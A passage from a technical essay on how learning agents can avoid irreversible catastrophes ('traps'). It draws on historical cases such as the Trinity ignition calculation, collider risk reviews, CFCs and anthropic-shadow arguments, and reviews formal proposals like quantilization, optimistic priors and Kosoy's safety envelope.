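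Evolution and populations of copies can therefore stop the regress for dangers that kill one member at a time. They need no prior knowledge of which berries are deadly, because some members die finding out. But they depend on conditions they don't create. The damage must stay with the victim or fade before it reaches everyone, which requires something like locality and dissipation. The next berry of the same kind must be just as poisonous, or the survivors learn nothing from the death. Replacing the dead also takes usable energy.

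People who build devices depend on the same conditions. Engineers learned to make steam boilers safe partly from boilers that exploded, and they could do so because an explosion destroyed a factory rather than a country.

An action that would kill everyone leaves nobody to warn others or pass on an inherited fear of it. People can learn about such an action only from weaker versions that they survive or from similar cases, and both methods rely on physical regularities. Where neither is available, the population's survival depends on such actions being rare or hard to carry out by accident. Parents, mentors and copies can't make the actions rarer or harder to carry out by accident without first knowing what they are.

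## Whether the actual world is forgiving

Kosoy thought that actions able to destroy everything are rare in our world. Evolution has produced new genes for billions of years, she argued, and if great destruction were easy to cause, one of those genes would have wiped out all life on Earth by now.

The commenter replied that most species have gone extinct. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts the share at over 99%. The commenter also would not accept an outcome in which 99% of people die, even if the rest could rebuild, or one in which humanity dies out and another intelligent species evolves later.

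Both sides can be right, because they were considering losses of different sizes. The survival of life is evidence that wiping out all life is hard, but any one species could still be easy to wipe out. Humans are harder to wipe out than most species. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments, and that people can learn about a threat and respond to it.

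Evolution's record is also weak evidence about what people might do, because mutations are random, while people deliberately search for powerful effects. Even so, living things have changed the whole planet at least once. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from microbes began to build up in the air. It was poisonous to much of the life at the time, and it probably killed many organisms, although life as a whole adapted.

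### Learning about nuclear war without having one

Kosoy roughly compared human history to a learner that gets many attempts. Each attempt is a human life, which can draw on what earlier people learned. The commenter objected that people avoid large traps by thinking. Avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought, and a learner that fully explored humanity's present options would have to start nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence.

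Kosoy replied that by "learning" she meant only doing well in a world one doesn't know at the start. Thompson sampling, for example, never tries an action the agent already knows is bad, and people know enough to rule out nuclear war.

The commenter then asked about an agent that isn't quite sure nuclear war is bad. Suppose it gives a 5% chance to a world in which nuclear war is good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time. With Thompson sampling, the agent would draw this world 5% of the time and start a war. If its beliefs stayed the same, the chance that it had started a war would pass one half by the 14th draw.

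Kosoy thought the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first. The optimistic prior she had sketched would give that hypothesis less weight, because a peaceful policy would do badly if war were good. The answer is right here, but the same rule might make an agent discount a true warning that its usual behaviour is ruinous.

Kosoy and the commenter agreed that a learner must know about some traps before it reaches them. Kosoy wanted to describe the worlds in which learners consistently get this knowledge in time, while the commenter expected that our world is not one of them. Nuclear tests, particle colliders and ozone loss show how much people have known about possible traps in advance.

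### A calculation before the first bomb

During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set off runaway fusion in the air. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the problem to Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, and other physicists. They had to rely on calculation because they couldn't try a small version first. Only a bomb could heat even a little air to such temperatures.

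Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the first test. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The most worrying reaction was between two nitrogen nuclei. Nobody had measured how readily they react, so the three physicists made pessimistic assumptions, including that nuclei react whenever they touch. They calculated how much energy the hot electrons radiate. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the surrounding air.

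The energy losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. But the ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of only about 1.6, according to the summary that Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes. The minimum was at around 100 billion degrees. The summary, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also quotes, adds that only bombs much larger than those being considered could produce such temperatures, and that another form of energy loss would then make the air even safer.

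Uniform laws made this prediction possible, because the physicists could apply what they knew about nuclei and radiation to air far hotter than any they had studied. Dissipation made the outcome safe. At a ratio of 1.6, the reaction resembles a forest fire in which each burning tree ignites about 0.6 others on average, so the fire dies out.

A factor of 1.6 is still a narrow margin for the survival of all life, and the three physicists acknowledged that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1954, bomb designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. An error of that size in the calculated fusion gains would have exceeded the margin, although the physicists had made pessimistic assumptions to guard against this.

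Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood did a more thorough calculation in 1979 and concluded that nothing could make the Earth's air or oceans burn in this way. But they found that if the oceans contained 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, an explosion of 20 million megatons could ignite them. That is about 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. So the laws of physics permit oceans that can burn, and ours are safe partly because they happen to contain little deuterium.

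### A collider and its natural counterparts

Kosoy noted that early experimenters with electricity and chemistry had few ways to make progress without taking risks. As far as she knew, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York was the first physics experiment, apart from the atomic bomb, that anyone seriously worried about. Physicists could raise these worries only because they already knew enough to name specific dangers, so the lack of earlier worries is poor evidence that earlier experiments were safe.

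RHIC smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Before it started in 2000, its laboratory asked a group of physicists to review several disaster scenarios. In one, the collisions produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. In another, the collisions shift empty space into a state of lower energy. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

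The reviewers relied heavily on natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, and the Moon still exists. But as with the spare panel, the natural collisions may differ importantly from the artificial ones. The heavy cosmic rays are mostly iron, which is lighter than gold. A strangelet from a cosmic ray would also hit the Moon at high speed and might break up before it did any harm, whereas two beams meeting head-on could produce one that is nearly at rest.

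Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz looked for a closer match in collisions between cosmic rays in space. These could produce slow strangelets, which might fall into stars and make them explode. Astronomers see few exploding stars, so Dar and his colleagues concluded that the risk from RHIC was at most about one in 50 million. Adrian Kent pointed out that even this risk would mean an expected 120 deaths in a world of six billion people, without counting future generations. Both figures are upper limits, however, and the true risk may be zero.

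In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general problem: an argument for a tiny risk may itself be wrong. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in 50 million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The total risk is then about one in eight million. Most of that comes from the possible flaw, so the total would still be one in ten million even if the argument had put the risk at zero.

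Nobody knows how large the risk is if the argument for safety is flawed. One in 10,000 may be far too high, since a flaw in the argument doesn't make an experiment dangerous. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions is therefore often more useful than a more precise version of the first.

### Damage that people noticed in time

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed ideal for refrigerators and spray cans because they don't burn and are hardly toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would slowly rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone over their Antarctic stations was disappearing each spring. Two years later, governments agreed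 to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol.

The commenter gave CFCs as an example of a trap that people avoided by reasoning from scientific and policy knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. Kosoy replied that people can pass on such knowledge, that CFCs didn't let a small group easily destroy humanity, and that people acted only after some damage was apparent. Her last point was not entirely right, since the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 based on the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. But the worldwide agreement came after the discovery of the ozone hole. The theory had failed to predict the hole, which depends on reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds.

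Humanity had time to respond because the chlorine built up over decades and did its worst damage first in a place where almost nobody lives. The damage can also fade, but slowly, because one of the main CFCs lasts about a century in the air. Scientists expect most of the ozone layer to recover around the middle of this century.

Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, thought this was partly luck. Chlorine and bromine compounds obey the same uniform and local laws, but atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone tens of times as effectively as chlorine. If industry had used bromine compounds instead, he argued, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before anyone was prepared for it.

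### How often nature kills a species like ours

Natural dangers leave a much longer record than inventions do. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the age of humanity to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the extinction rate is a constant $\mu$ per year, the chance of surviving for $t$ years is

$$P(T\ge t)=e^{-\mu t}$$

where $T$ is the lifespan of the species. Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If its yearly risk had been one in 1,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in $10^{87}$, so we can rule this rate out.

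Lower rates are harder to exclude, and the limit depends on how unlikely a history we are willing to accept. A risk of about one in 14,000 per year gives a one in a million chance of surviving for 200,000 years, and a risk of one in 87,000 gives a 10% chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider the risk nearly certain to be below the first figure and likely to be below the second. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the second limit becomes one in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01% per century.

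They checked these limits against other evidence. Fossil estimates for mammals go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. The typical human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years. The extinction rates implied by these figures are all below the most cautious limit.

The same formula gives a much lower limit for a larger loss. Life on Earth is nearly four billion years old, so by the 10% standard the yearly risk of losing all of it is below about one in 1.7 billion. That limit is roughly 20,000 times lower than the one for our species. Neither limit covers a disaster that kills 99% of people without causing extinction.

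The method only covers risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a rough comparison for nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused human extinction, the risk that year was at least one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit for natural risks. Both inputs are guesses, but if they are roughly right, most of the danger to humanity now comes from its own actions, and we can learn little about that danger from the 200,000-year record.

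### What survivors can infer

Only survivors can study their own survival, and some researchers think that this biases the evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, imagine an eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity would survive with probability 0.1. Among the possible histories with survivors, only one in 11 contains the eruption, because

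$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5+0.5\times0.1}=\frac1{11}$$

People who judged the risk by their own past would apparently underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor is larger for deadlier events, and an event that nobody survives never appears in any observer's past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the absence of such an event from our past should give us no confidence that we are safe from it. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued that colliders can't destroy empty space because cosmic rays have not done so. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be here to notice if cosmic rays had.

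Ćirković and colleagues saw a possible sign of the effect in the lack of large, recent impact craters on Earth. In the forum discussion *Anthropic shadow or the dark dusk of disaster*, a reader replotted the crater data and found even less sign of the effect than in the original graph.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues addressed the objection by modelling the time a species needs before it can study its own past. If this step happens by chance at a constant rate, their limits change by less than a factor of two, however slow the rate. Suppose extinction usually came within 1,000 years, but developing science usually took a million. The few species that developed science would then have done so unusually early, and would look back on a history of about 1,000 years rather than our 200,000. The bias becomes serious only if early science is practically impossible, which they consider implausible.

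Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct. A Martian studying the Earth would exist whatever happened there, so the Martian, unlike people on Earth, could have found a dead planet. But both would know the same facts about the Earth's history, so they should draw the same conclusions about its risks.

The eruption example shows where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong. Suppose people have survived 22 periods and find traces of two eruptions, a frequency of one in 11. They want to know whether the true chance of an eruption per period is one in 11 or one half.

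- Surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if the chance is one in 11.
- Given that they survived, finding exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the chance is one half.
- Together, the evidence favours one in 11 by more than 5,000 to one.

The supposed bias comes from counting only the second piece of evidence. Thomas finds that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make the same mistake in their correction, because they take for granted that humans lived long enough to develop science, which is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* had already made a similar objection to Ćirković and colleagues' argument.

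Thomas acknowledges that the answer depends on a disputed question about how people should reason from their own existence. We could instead start by imagining that we don't know who we are, and finding out can then change the odds. But it would be strange if we had to settle that question before estimating the bias of a coin. If Thomas is right, the long record of harmless lightning is as good evidence for us as for a Martian, despite the earlier doubt about it.

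Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid the problem by using the age of the Earth. If disasters often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. Turchin reports that they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen no more than once in a billion years. But he thinks this kind of reasoning doesn't work for the question of whether the Earth will stay habitable.

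Even on Thomas's view, survival is evidence only about dangers that humanity has faced repeatedly. Neither we nor the Martian have a track record for judging whether it is safe to press a new button for the first time.

### Worlds with nobody in them

Matthias Dellago suggests that intelligence would hardly develop in a universe without locality, and the same could be true of a universe without the other regularities. If the laws changed daily or every disturbance spread without limit, nothing as complicated as a brain would last long enough to learn. If so, anyone who asks why the world is regular must live in a fairly regular one.

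That doesn't explain how the regularities protect a learner, just as an audition explains why everyone in a choir can sing but not how they learned.

The suggestion also gives no assurance about the future. Observers need only a world that has been forgiving enough to produce them. A world with a deadly button that nobody has pressed yet has just as many observers today as one without the button. The suggestion also doesn't help an agent decide which buttons to avoid.

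### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one mainly through luck, since it cannot put a ball back.

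In his best-known example, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But physicists had no way of knowing that before they understood nuclear reactions.

This challenges Kosoy's observation that a single person or small group would find it hard to lead all of humanity into a trap. That may be true of the technologies people have had so far, but one discovery could make it false. Uniform physical laws would make matters worse, because a recipe for a cheap homemade bomb would work anywhere.

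Even after a long series of harmless inventions, the chance of eventually drawing a black ball can be high. Suppose none of the first 1,000 inventions was a black ball, the share of black balls in the urn is fixed, and we initially considered every possible share equally likely. The chance that the next ball is black is then about one in 1,000, but the chance of at least one black ball among the next 1,000 is about one half. The true risk could be lower, because people can examine an invention before they use it, or higher, because later inventions tend to be more powerful. Average losses from a heavy-tailed risk can also look small until the first very large loss.

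Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless humanity becomes much better at preventing dangerous acts and at solving global problems together. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, and humanity might recover from that, so a black ball is not always a trap in the sense used here. Preventing every dangerous act might require very intrusive surveillance, which could itself create a trap if a tyrant gained control of it.

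Kosoy did not claim that the world would stay favourable as people became more powerful. She said her hypothesis was not encouraging about humanity's chances of surviving the risks from advanced AI, though she later called this very speculative.

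## Attempts to state the regularities formally

Nobody can prove a theorem from the claim that our world is fairly forgiving. A proof needs a precise assumption, and Kosoy suggested several in the 2018 exchange. To explain how learners do well despite traps, an assumption has to pass four tests:

- It deals with the two-button example, either by excluding world X or world Y or by giving the learner safe evidence about which of them it is in.
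- It plausibly holds in our world.
- It isn't just another name for learnability, which is what we want to explain.
- It allows an algorithm that an agent with limited computing power could run.

Excluding just one of the two worlds would be arbitrary, because they differ only in the labels on the buttons. As Kosoy noted, an assumption that treats the buttons alike would have to exclude both.

### Two obstacles

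The simplest idea is to assume that the agent's prior contains few traps. Whether the prior meets this assumption depends on which part of the uncertainty counts as the agent's ignorance and which part as chance, as in the example of the fair coin inside the world. The agent's predictions are the same either way, so they don't determine how to divide the uncertainty.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a way to draw this line, though for a different problem. Suppose an agent has to guess a password of 20 binary digits and starts again after each wrong guess. This world has no traps and a short description, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in about 20 steps. Yet a learner needs about ten million steps on average to find it. Kosoy suggests splitting the description of such a world into a program, which contains its structure, and random data. The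 agent would then be expected to learn only the program quickly. By the same rule, the wiring of a single panel would presumably count as chance, since it is one random bit. That would remove the trap by definition without making the learner safer.

We could instead assume that a safe policy exists. This assumption excludes neither X, where pressing A is safe, nor Y, where pressing B is safe. A stronger assumption is that a single policy rarely falls into traps in any world of the class. This excludes every class that contains both X and Y, but Kosoy noticed that it holds for every learnable class. If a learning method has vanishing regret in every world of a class, it can't often fall into traps there, so the method is itself such a policy. The assumption becomes informative only if we restrict the policy, for example by requiring that it be easy to compute.

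### Exploring in stages

Kosoy's earliest proposal involves a series of learners $A_0, A_1, A_2,\dots$, each more powerful than the one before. Her example was evolution, then humanity, then an individual or small group. $A_0$ falls into traps at a rate of at most $\epsilon_0$ and runs for a time $T_0$ short enough that $\epsilon_0T_0$ is far below 1. $A_1$ starts with everything $A_0$ observed, and with that knowledge its rate is at most $\epsilon_1$. The same holds for each later learner, so the total risk is at most

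$$\epsilon_0T_0+\epsilon_1T_1+\epsilon_2T_2+\dots$$

If every stage has the same 1% risk, one of the learners will almost surely fall into a trap eventually. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each stage, the total risk never exceeds 2%. A long series of stages is therefore safe only if knowledge of the dangers grows faster than the power to cause them.

A learner could survive the two buttons in this way if $A_0$ was too weak to reach the real panel and played only with the toy one. But the toy must be wired like the real one, and the proposal assumes that such evidence will be available in time. Kosoy raised this problem. Whether a world has local laws depends only on that world, but whether an agent knows enough in time also depends on which other worlds it considers possible. The assumption is therefore about the whole prior, and she wasn't sure that it amounted to more than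 assuming that the prior is learnable.

It is also doubtful that our world meets the condition. If a cheap homemade nuclear bomb had been possible, people might have built one before they understood the danger. The commenter objected instead that a long series of learners is unnecessary, because at some point the learners can think and should use thinking to steer the future.

### Giving more weight to worlds where the agent does well

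Kosoy then sketched a prior $\xi$ that satisfies

$$\xi(\mu)\ \propto\ \xi_0(\mu)\,e^{-\beta R(\mu)}$$

Here $\xi_0$ is an ordinary prior that favours simple worlds, and $\beta$ sets the degree of optimism. $R(\mu)$ is the regret, in world $\mu$, of an agent that acts almost optimally according to $\xi$. The definition is circular because the prior determines the agent's policy, the policy determines the regret, and the regret determines the prior, so a solution is a prior that reproduces itself. Kosoy added a parameter $\theta$ for how often the agent departs from its best action, so that worlds where small errors are ruinous lose weight too.

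Suppose $\xi_0$ makes X and Y equally likely, and $\theta$ is small. If the agent leans towards X, it almost always presses A, which gives a regret per step of about 0 in X and 2 in Y. The formula then makes X more likely than Y by a factor of $e^{2\beta}$, which is about 55 for $\beta=2$, and so confirms the agent's choice of A. But if the agent leans towards Y, the same calculation gives odds of about 55 to 1 for Y and confirms the choice of B. The formula therefore doesn't show which button is safe, and an agent that follows it may be very confident in a choice that leads to hell.

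In a third solution, both worlds remain equally likely and the agent tosses a coin. If the agent picks A over B with odds of $e^{(V_A-V_B)/\theta}$, where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the expected values of the buttons, the coin toss is the only solution when $\theta\ge\beta$. So the agent is either undecided or confident without evidence.

The formula doesn't reliably cure "Bayesian paranoia" either. Suppose lifting an arm gives the agent a reward of 0.1 per step in a harmless world but leads to −1 per step forever after in a deadly one, while doing nothing gives 0. Let $\xi_0$ give the deadly world a probability of 10%, and let $\beta=2$. An agent that never lifts its arm has a regret of 0.1 in the harmless world and none in the deadly one. The formula therefore raises the deadly world's probability to about 12%, and the agent still doesn't lift its arm. An agent that does lift it has a regret of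 1 in the deadly world, whose probability falls to about 1.5%, so lifting seems worthwhile.

Kosoy mentioned the option of keeping only solutions that no other solution improves on. This would favour lifting the arm, because that solution has the lower expected regret. But it would favour lifting the arm just as much if the movement really were deadly, and it doesn't help with the buttons, where both confident solutions are equally good. The formula also doesn't refer to space, time or causes, so there is no physical fact we could check to see whether it suits our world.

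### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Kosoy's idea that the world is effectively reversible for agents that don't depart too far from a baseline policy is easier to make precise. Suppose the baseline policy leads into a trap with probability $\epsilon$, and a new policy makes no course of events more than $k$ times as likely as it was before. Adding up all the courses of events $h$ that contain a trap gives

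$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{trap})=\sum_h P_{\text{new}}(h)\ \le\ k\sum_h P_{\text{base}}(h)=k\,\epsilon$$

Jessica Taylor's method of quantilization limits the risk of falling into a trap, and the agent doesn't need to know what the traps are or where they lie. The agent ranks the things a baseline policy might do and picks at random from the best $1/k$ of them. If the baseline policy falls into a trap with probability $\epsilon$, the agent does so with probability at most $k\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ and $k=1{,}000$, the risk is at most one in 1,000. The agent can make this choice by sampling a few thousand plans from the baseline policy, so the method is feasible if sampling takes little compute.

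However, the limit $k$ applies to a whole course of events, and small departures from the baseline policy multiply. If at every step a policy doubles the probability of the action it takes, it uses up a limit of 1,000 in ten steps. If it raises that probability by 1% each time, the limit lasts for 694 steps. The limit also forbids any action that the baseline policy never takes, however safe that action is.

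At the two-button panel, a baseline policy of tossing a coin has $\epsilon=\tfrac12$, so the bound is useless. A baseline policy of always pressing the correct button would make the learner safe, much as an advisor does, but someone would already have to know which button is correct.

The customs of a people that has survived for thousands of years are a reasonable real-world candidate for a baseline policy, and they are simple enough to avoid the objection that the safe policy is just the learner itself. But the risk of following them can change with circumstances. A fishing method that a few villages can use for centuries without harming a bay may empty it when a hundred villages use it.

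### Extrapolating from the safe part of the world

Kosoy also suggested using the fact that many functions in nature are analytic. A function is analytic if, near every point, a power series ($c_0+c_1x+c_2x^2+\dots$) gives its exact value. Two analytic functions that agree on a short interval agree everywhere. A learner that knew exactly how small, safe doses of a substance affect the body could therefore, in principle, calculate the effect of a fatal dose. This is impossible for arbitrary computable functions, because a program may contain an "if" clause that has no effect until the dose passes a certain level.

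But real measurements are never exact. Suppose the chance of death from a dose $x$ is

$$h(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-50(x-2)}}$$

This function is analytic. At a dose of 1 it is about $2\times10^{-22}$, and at a dose of 3 it is almost exactly 1. No feasible experiment with doses up to 1 could distinguish this substance from a harmless one.

A usable assumption must therefore also limit how complicated the function can be. If two polynomials of degree 5 differ by at most one millionth between $x=-1$ and $x=1$, they differ by at most 0.0034 at $x=3$. For polynomials of degree 10, that difference can be about 23. The assumption is also least reliable around sudden changes, which cause many of the dangers. Physicists describe the freezing of water by functions that are not analytic at the freezing point, so extrapolating from warmer water would not have prevented the damage to the pipes.

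An agent could extrapolate from the effects of a dial that gradually made the room more or less pleasant, but not from the two buttons, since each is either pressed or not. Kosoy thought this approach would be relatively easy to formalize for MDPs with continuous states, but finding the best policy in such an MDP is infeasible in general.

Her remaining suggestion is to assume that the agent can work out the whole environment from its safe starting region. This allows traps outside that region. A class of environments that meets the assumption can't include both X and Y, because they look the same until the agent presses a button, unless something in the room distinguishes them. For example, if a lamp is green in X and red in Y, the agent only has to look at the lamp.

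The learner also has to know what the colours mean, and a class in which green goes with Y meets the assumption equally well. If the room can look 1,000 different ways, each matched to one of the two wirings, there are about $10^{301}$ possible codes. This illustrates Kosoy's point that the assumption still needs a criterion for choosing among priors. Uniform laws could provide part of that criterion by favouring codes in which the same kind of lamp means the same thing everywhere. The learner must also recognise the edge of the safe region before crossing it.

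### Structured worlds

In 2018, Kosoy hoped that one assumption might explain both why the world is easy to learn and why it is fairly safe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) largely treats the two as separate problems.

To make learning feasible, Kosoy looks for a "frugal" prior. Such a prior favours simple worlds, is rich enough for realistic models, and lets the agent find a nearly optimal policy for each possible world in a reasonable time. AIXI fails the last requirement because it describes worlds with arbitrary programs, which may run for a very long time or never stop. Kosoy wants a language that describes worlds as combinations of parts, such as separate places, or processes that run at different scales or speeds.

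One candidate, which she calls compositional polytope-MDPs, has one operation that combines parts that don't interact and another that arranges processes in a hierarchy from slow to fast. The time needed to calculate the best policy grows only polynomially with the length of the description. A description of 100 separate machines with ten states each can be short, although together they have $10^{100}$ possible states.

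This language comes closest to stating the physical items on the 2018 list mathematically, since it covers the separation of places and of timescales. But it makes learning faster, not safer. Kosoy asks for a good regret bound only "if we assume away traps", and the language still allows one of the 100 machines to break forever.

Foreground MDPs, another proposal in the agenda, reduce the part of the world that has to be free of traps. They divide the state into a background $s$ and a foreground $t$. The agent's action $a$ may affect the foreground, but the background follows its own course:

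$$P(s'\mid s,t,a)=P(s'\mid s)$$

For a farmer, the sun and the weather are background, and the fields are foreground. The diameter of the foreground measures how long the farmer needs to restore the fields. The diameter of the whole world may be infinite, because the same weather may never return. Kosoy hopes to prove regret bounds that depend only on the diameter of the foreground.

This condition fits the sun well. It fits the weather only if we treat the weather as random, and even then, human-caused climate change would violate it.

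In the two-button panel, hell and heaven are both in the foreground, and an agent can't get from one to the other, so the foreground's diameter is infinite and the bound would not apply. A finite diameter is also harder to justify when dealing with other agents because, as the agenda points out, they have memory. If a farmer robs a neighbour, returning the stolen goods doesn't make the neighbour forget the theft.

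### Widening the set of safe actions

Kosoy's "Expanding Safety Envelope" allows environments to contain traps and describes an agent that tries to avoid them. It assumes that the agent knows at least one safe action in every state it can reach by safe actions. In one version, each hypothesis about the world comes with a list of safe actions for each state. The agent takes only actions listed as safe under every hypothesis it still considers possible. Its observations rule out some hypotheses, which may let it take new actions, and trying these may rule out more hypotheses.

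If the learner knows that the toy panel and the real one are wired the same way, it has two hypotheses, and both list the toy's buttons as safe. The learner presses A on the toy and receives +1, which rules out the hypothesis that B is the good button. Every remaining hypothesis now lists button A on the real panel as safe, so the learner can press it.

If the panels may differ, the same test leaves two hypotheses that disagree about the real panel, so the learner has no safe action when the minute runs out. A uniform law can therefore enlarge the set of safe actions by ruling out hypotheses that would otherwise exclude some of them.

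For a modest number of states and hypotheses, an agent can calculate in a reasonable time whether this procedure will leave it without a safe action. By contrast, checking whether an arbitrary prior with traps is learnable is NP-hard, so every known method takes impractically long in the worst case. Regret would be measured against the best policy that uses only actions the agent could have discovered to be safe, so it would not include the loss from missing a shortcut whose safety the agent could never have confirmed.

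*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that under a rich prior, no new action ever becomes certainly safe, because some hypothesis always fits everything the agent has seen so far and makes its next action fatal. The agent would have to ignore very improbable hypotheses and accept a small risk. Kosoy hopes for a guarantee that applies whenever the agent's current beliefs come close to a simpler prior for which the procedure works. For example, if the two never differ by more than one percentage point in the probability of any event, the chance of falling into a trap can be at most one percentage point higher than under the simpler prior.

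Optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2, which try whatever might turn out to be excellent, fail badly when there are traps. More generally, she proposes exploring optimistically when resolving uncertainty risks only a small loss, and pessimistically when it risks a large one. Doing so could also speed up learning in worlds without traps, where the worst possible mistake often determines the whole regret bound, even if a sensible learner would never make it.

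Engineers already use related methods on real machines. They start with a set of policies they know to be safe and gradually extend it, relying on regularity assumptions about the safety limits. Methods with such safety guarantees often perform poorly on complex tasks.

### Agents that can experiment by thinking

The commenter had insisted that people avoid traps such as nuclear war by thinking. Kosoy later tried to include thinking in the theory through work on metacognitive agents. Such an agent can act on the outside world, run programs and observe their output, and it learns about computations much as it learns about anything else.

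The main assumption is that running most programs does no irreversible harm. For example, an agent can simulate a nuclear war without starting one. So even if the outside world is full of traps, the agent can learn about computations by trial and error and use the results to plan its actions.

In a simplified model, the agent has a prior that isn't learnable, but it can calculate what the prior predicts after any series of actions and observations. It uses these predictions as a simulator and searches for simpler descriptions of its situation, such as a rule that identifies a set of safe actions. It then acts on the description it finds instead of the full prior. Kosoy calls the resulting guarantees "opportunistic" because the agent may not find a useful description, but can use one whenever its current beliefs allow for one.

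Simulation can't supply information that the agent's beliefs don't contain. At the two-button panel, an agent that simulates its prior a million times will find that A leads to heaven in about half of the runs. If there is also a matching toy panel, the simulations would show that the agent does better by testing the toy first. So metacognition helps an agent find safe experiments but doesn't ensure that any exist. It also depends on the simulator modelling the dangers accurately.

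Kosoy's funding proposal for her research group, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists how agents navigate traps among the things a theory of metacognitive agents can explain. The proposal describes a separate theory of how learners exploit the compositional structure of the world, which could make learning exponentially faster. The regularities of physics would thus mainly make learning more efficient, while the theory of metacognitive agents would deal with traps.

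The group's recent papers concern other parts of the agenda. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study learners whose hypotheses describe the world only partly. This matters because the real world is too complicated for any practical agent to describe fully. They improve the best known regret bounds in two settings but don't address how much computation the learner needs. In the theory they extend, the learner has the same options in every round, so an earlier mistake can't remove any of them. *Ambiguous Online Learning*, which Kosoy announced in June 2025, is about a learner that may give several predictions at once. Neither paper solves the problem of the two buttons.

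### Does physics-aware learnability cover traps?

*Physics-Aware Learnability* (Bang and Cho, 2026) also uses physical limits to make an intractable learning problem manageable. In its example, a learner receives random points between 0 and 1 and has to name a finite set that captures almost as much of the underlying distribution's probability as possible. Shai Ben-David and colleagues had shown that the usual axioms of mathematics don't settle whether this problem is learnable.

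Bang and Cho remove the paradox by noting that real instruments have limited precision. If an instrument sorts the points into a countable list of bins, the learner can name every bin up to the highest one observed. The learner needs only 29 observations to capture at least 90% of the probability with 95% confidence.

They define a task by a set of possible environments $\theta$, a set of possible answers $h$, and a score $U(\theta,h)$. The task is learnable with given physical means if some procedure produces an answer $H$ that satisfies

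$$P\big(U(\theta,H)\ge \max_h U(\theta,h)-\epsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

in every environment. The learner gathers data within a fixed budget, gives one answer, and receives a score. Its experiments have no effect on what it can achieve later, so this is a theory of passive learning, and it doesn't cover traps.

We can describe the two buttons in these terms by letting the answer be A or B. Since the learner has no data about the wiring, no procedure can be right more than half the time in both worlds. But the definition can't represent the fact that pressing a button is the only way to get the data and may destroy the learner. Under this definition, even quantum measurements, which disturb the particles they measure, only use up part of the learner's budget.

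Bang and Cho also show that for finite physical models, standard optimization methods can decide whether a successful learner exists. This is encouraging for the approach of building physical limits into the definition of learning. However, the result relies on the task's simple form and doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of checking priors with traps.

### Guarantees or a good prior

The commenter proposed instead to keep both button worlds, maximise expected value, and look for a prior that suits our world, without a guarantee for every environment in a class. They thought such guarantees could apply to limited optimisation problems but not to steering a civilisation. Learning theory might still help people choose the prior.

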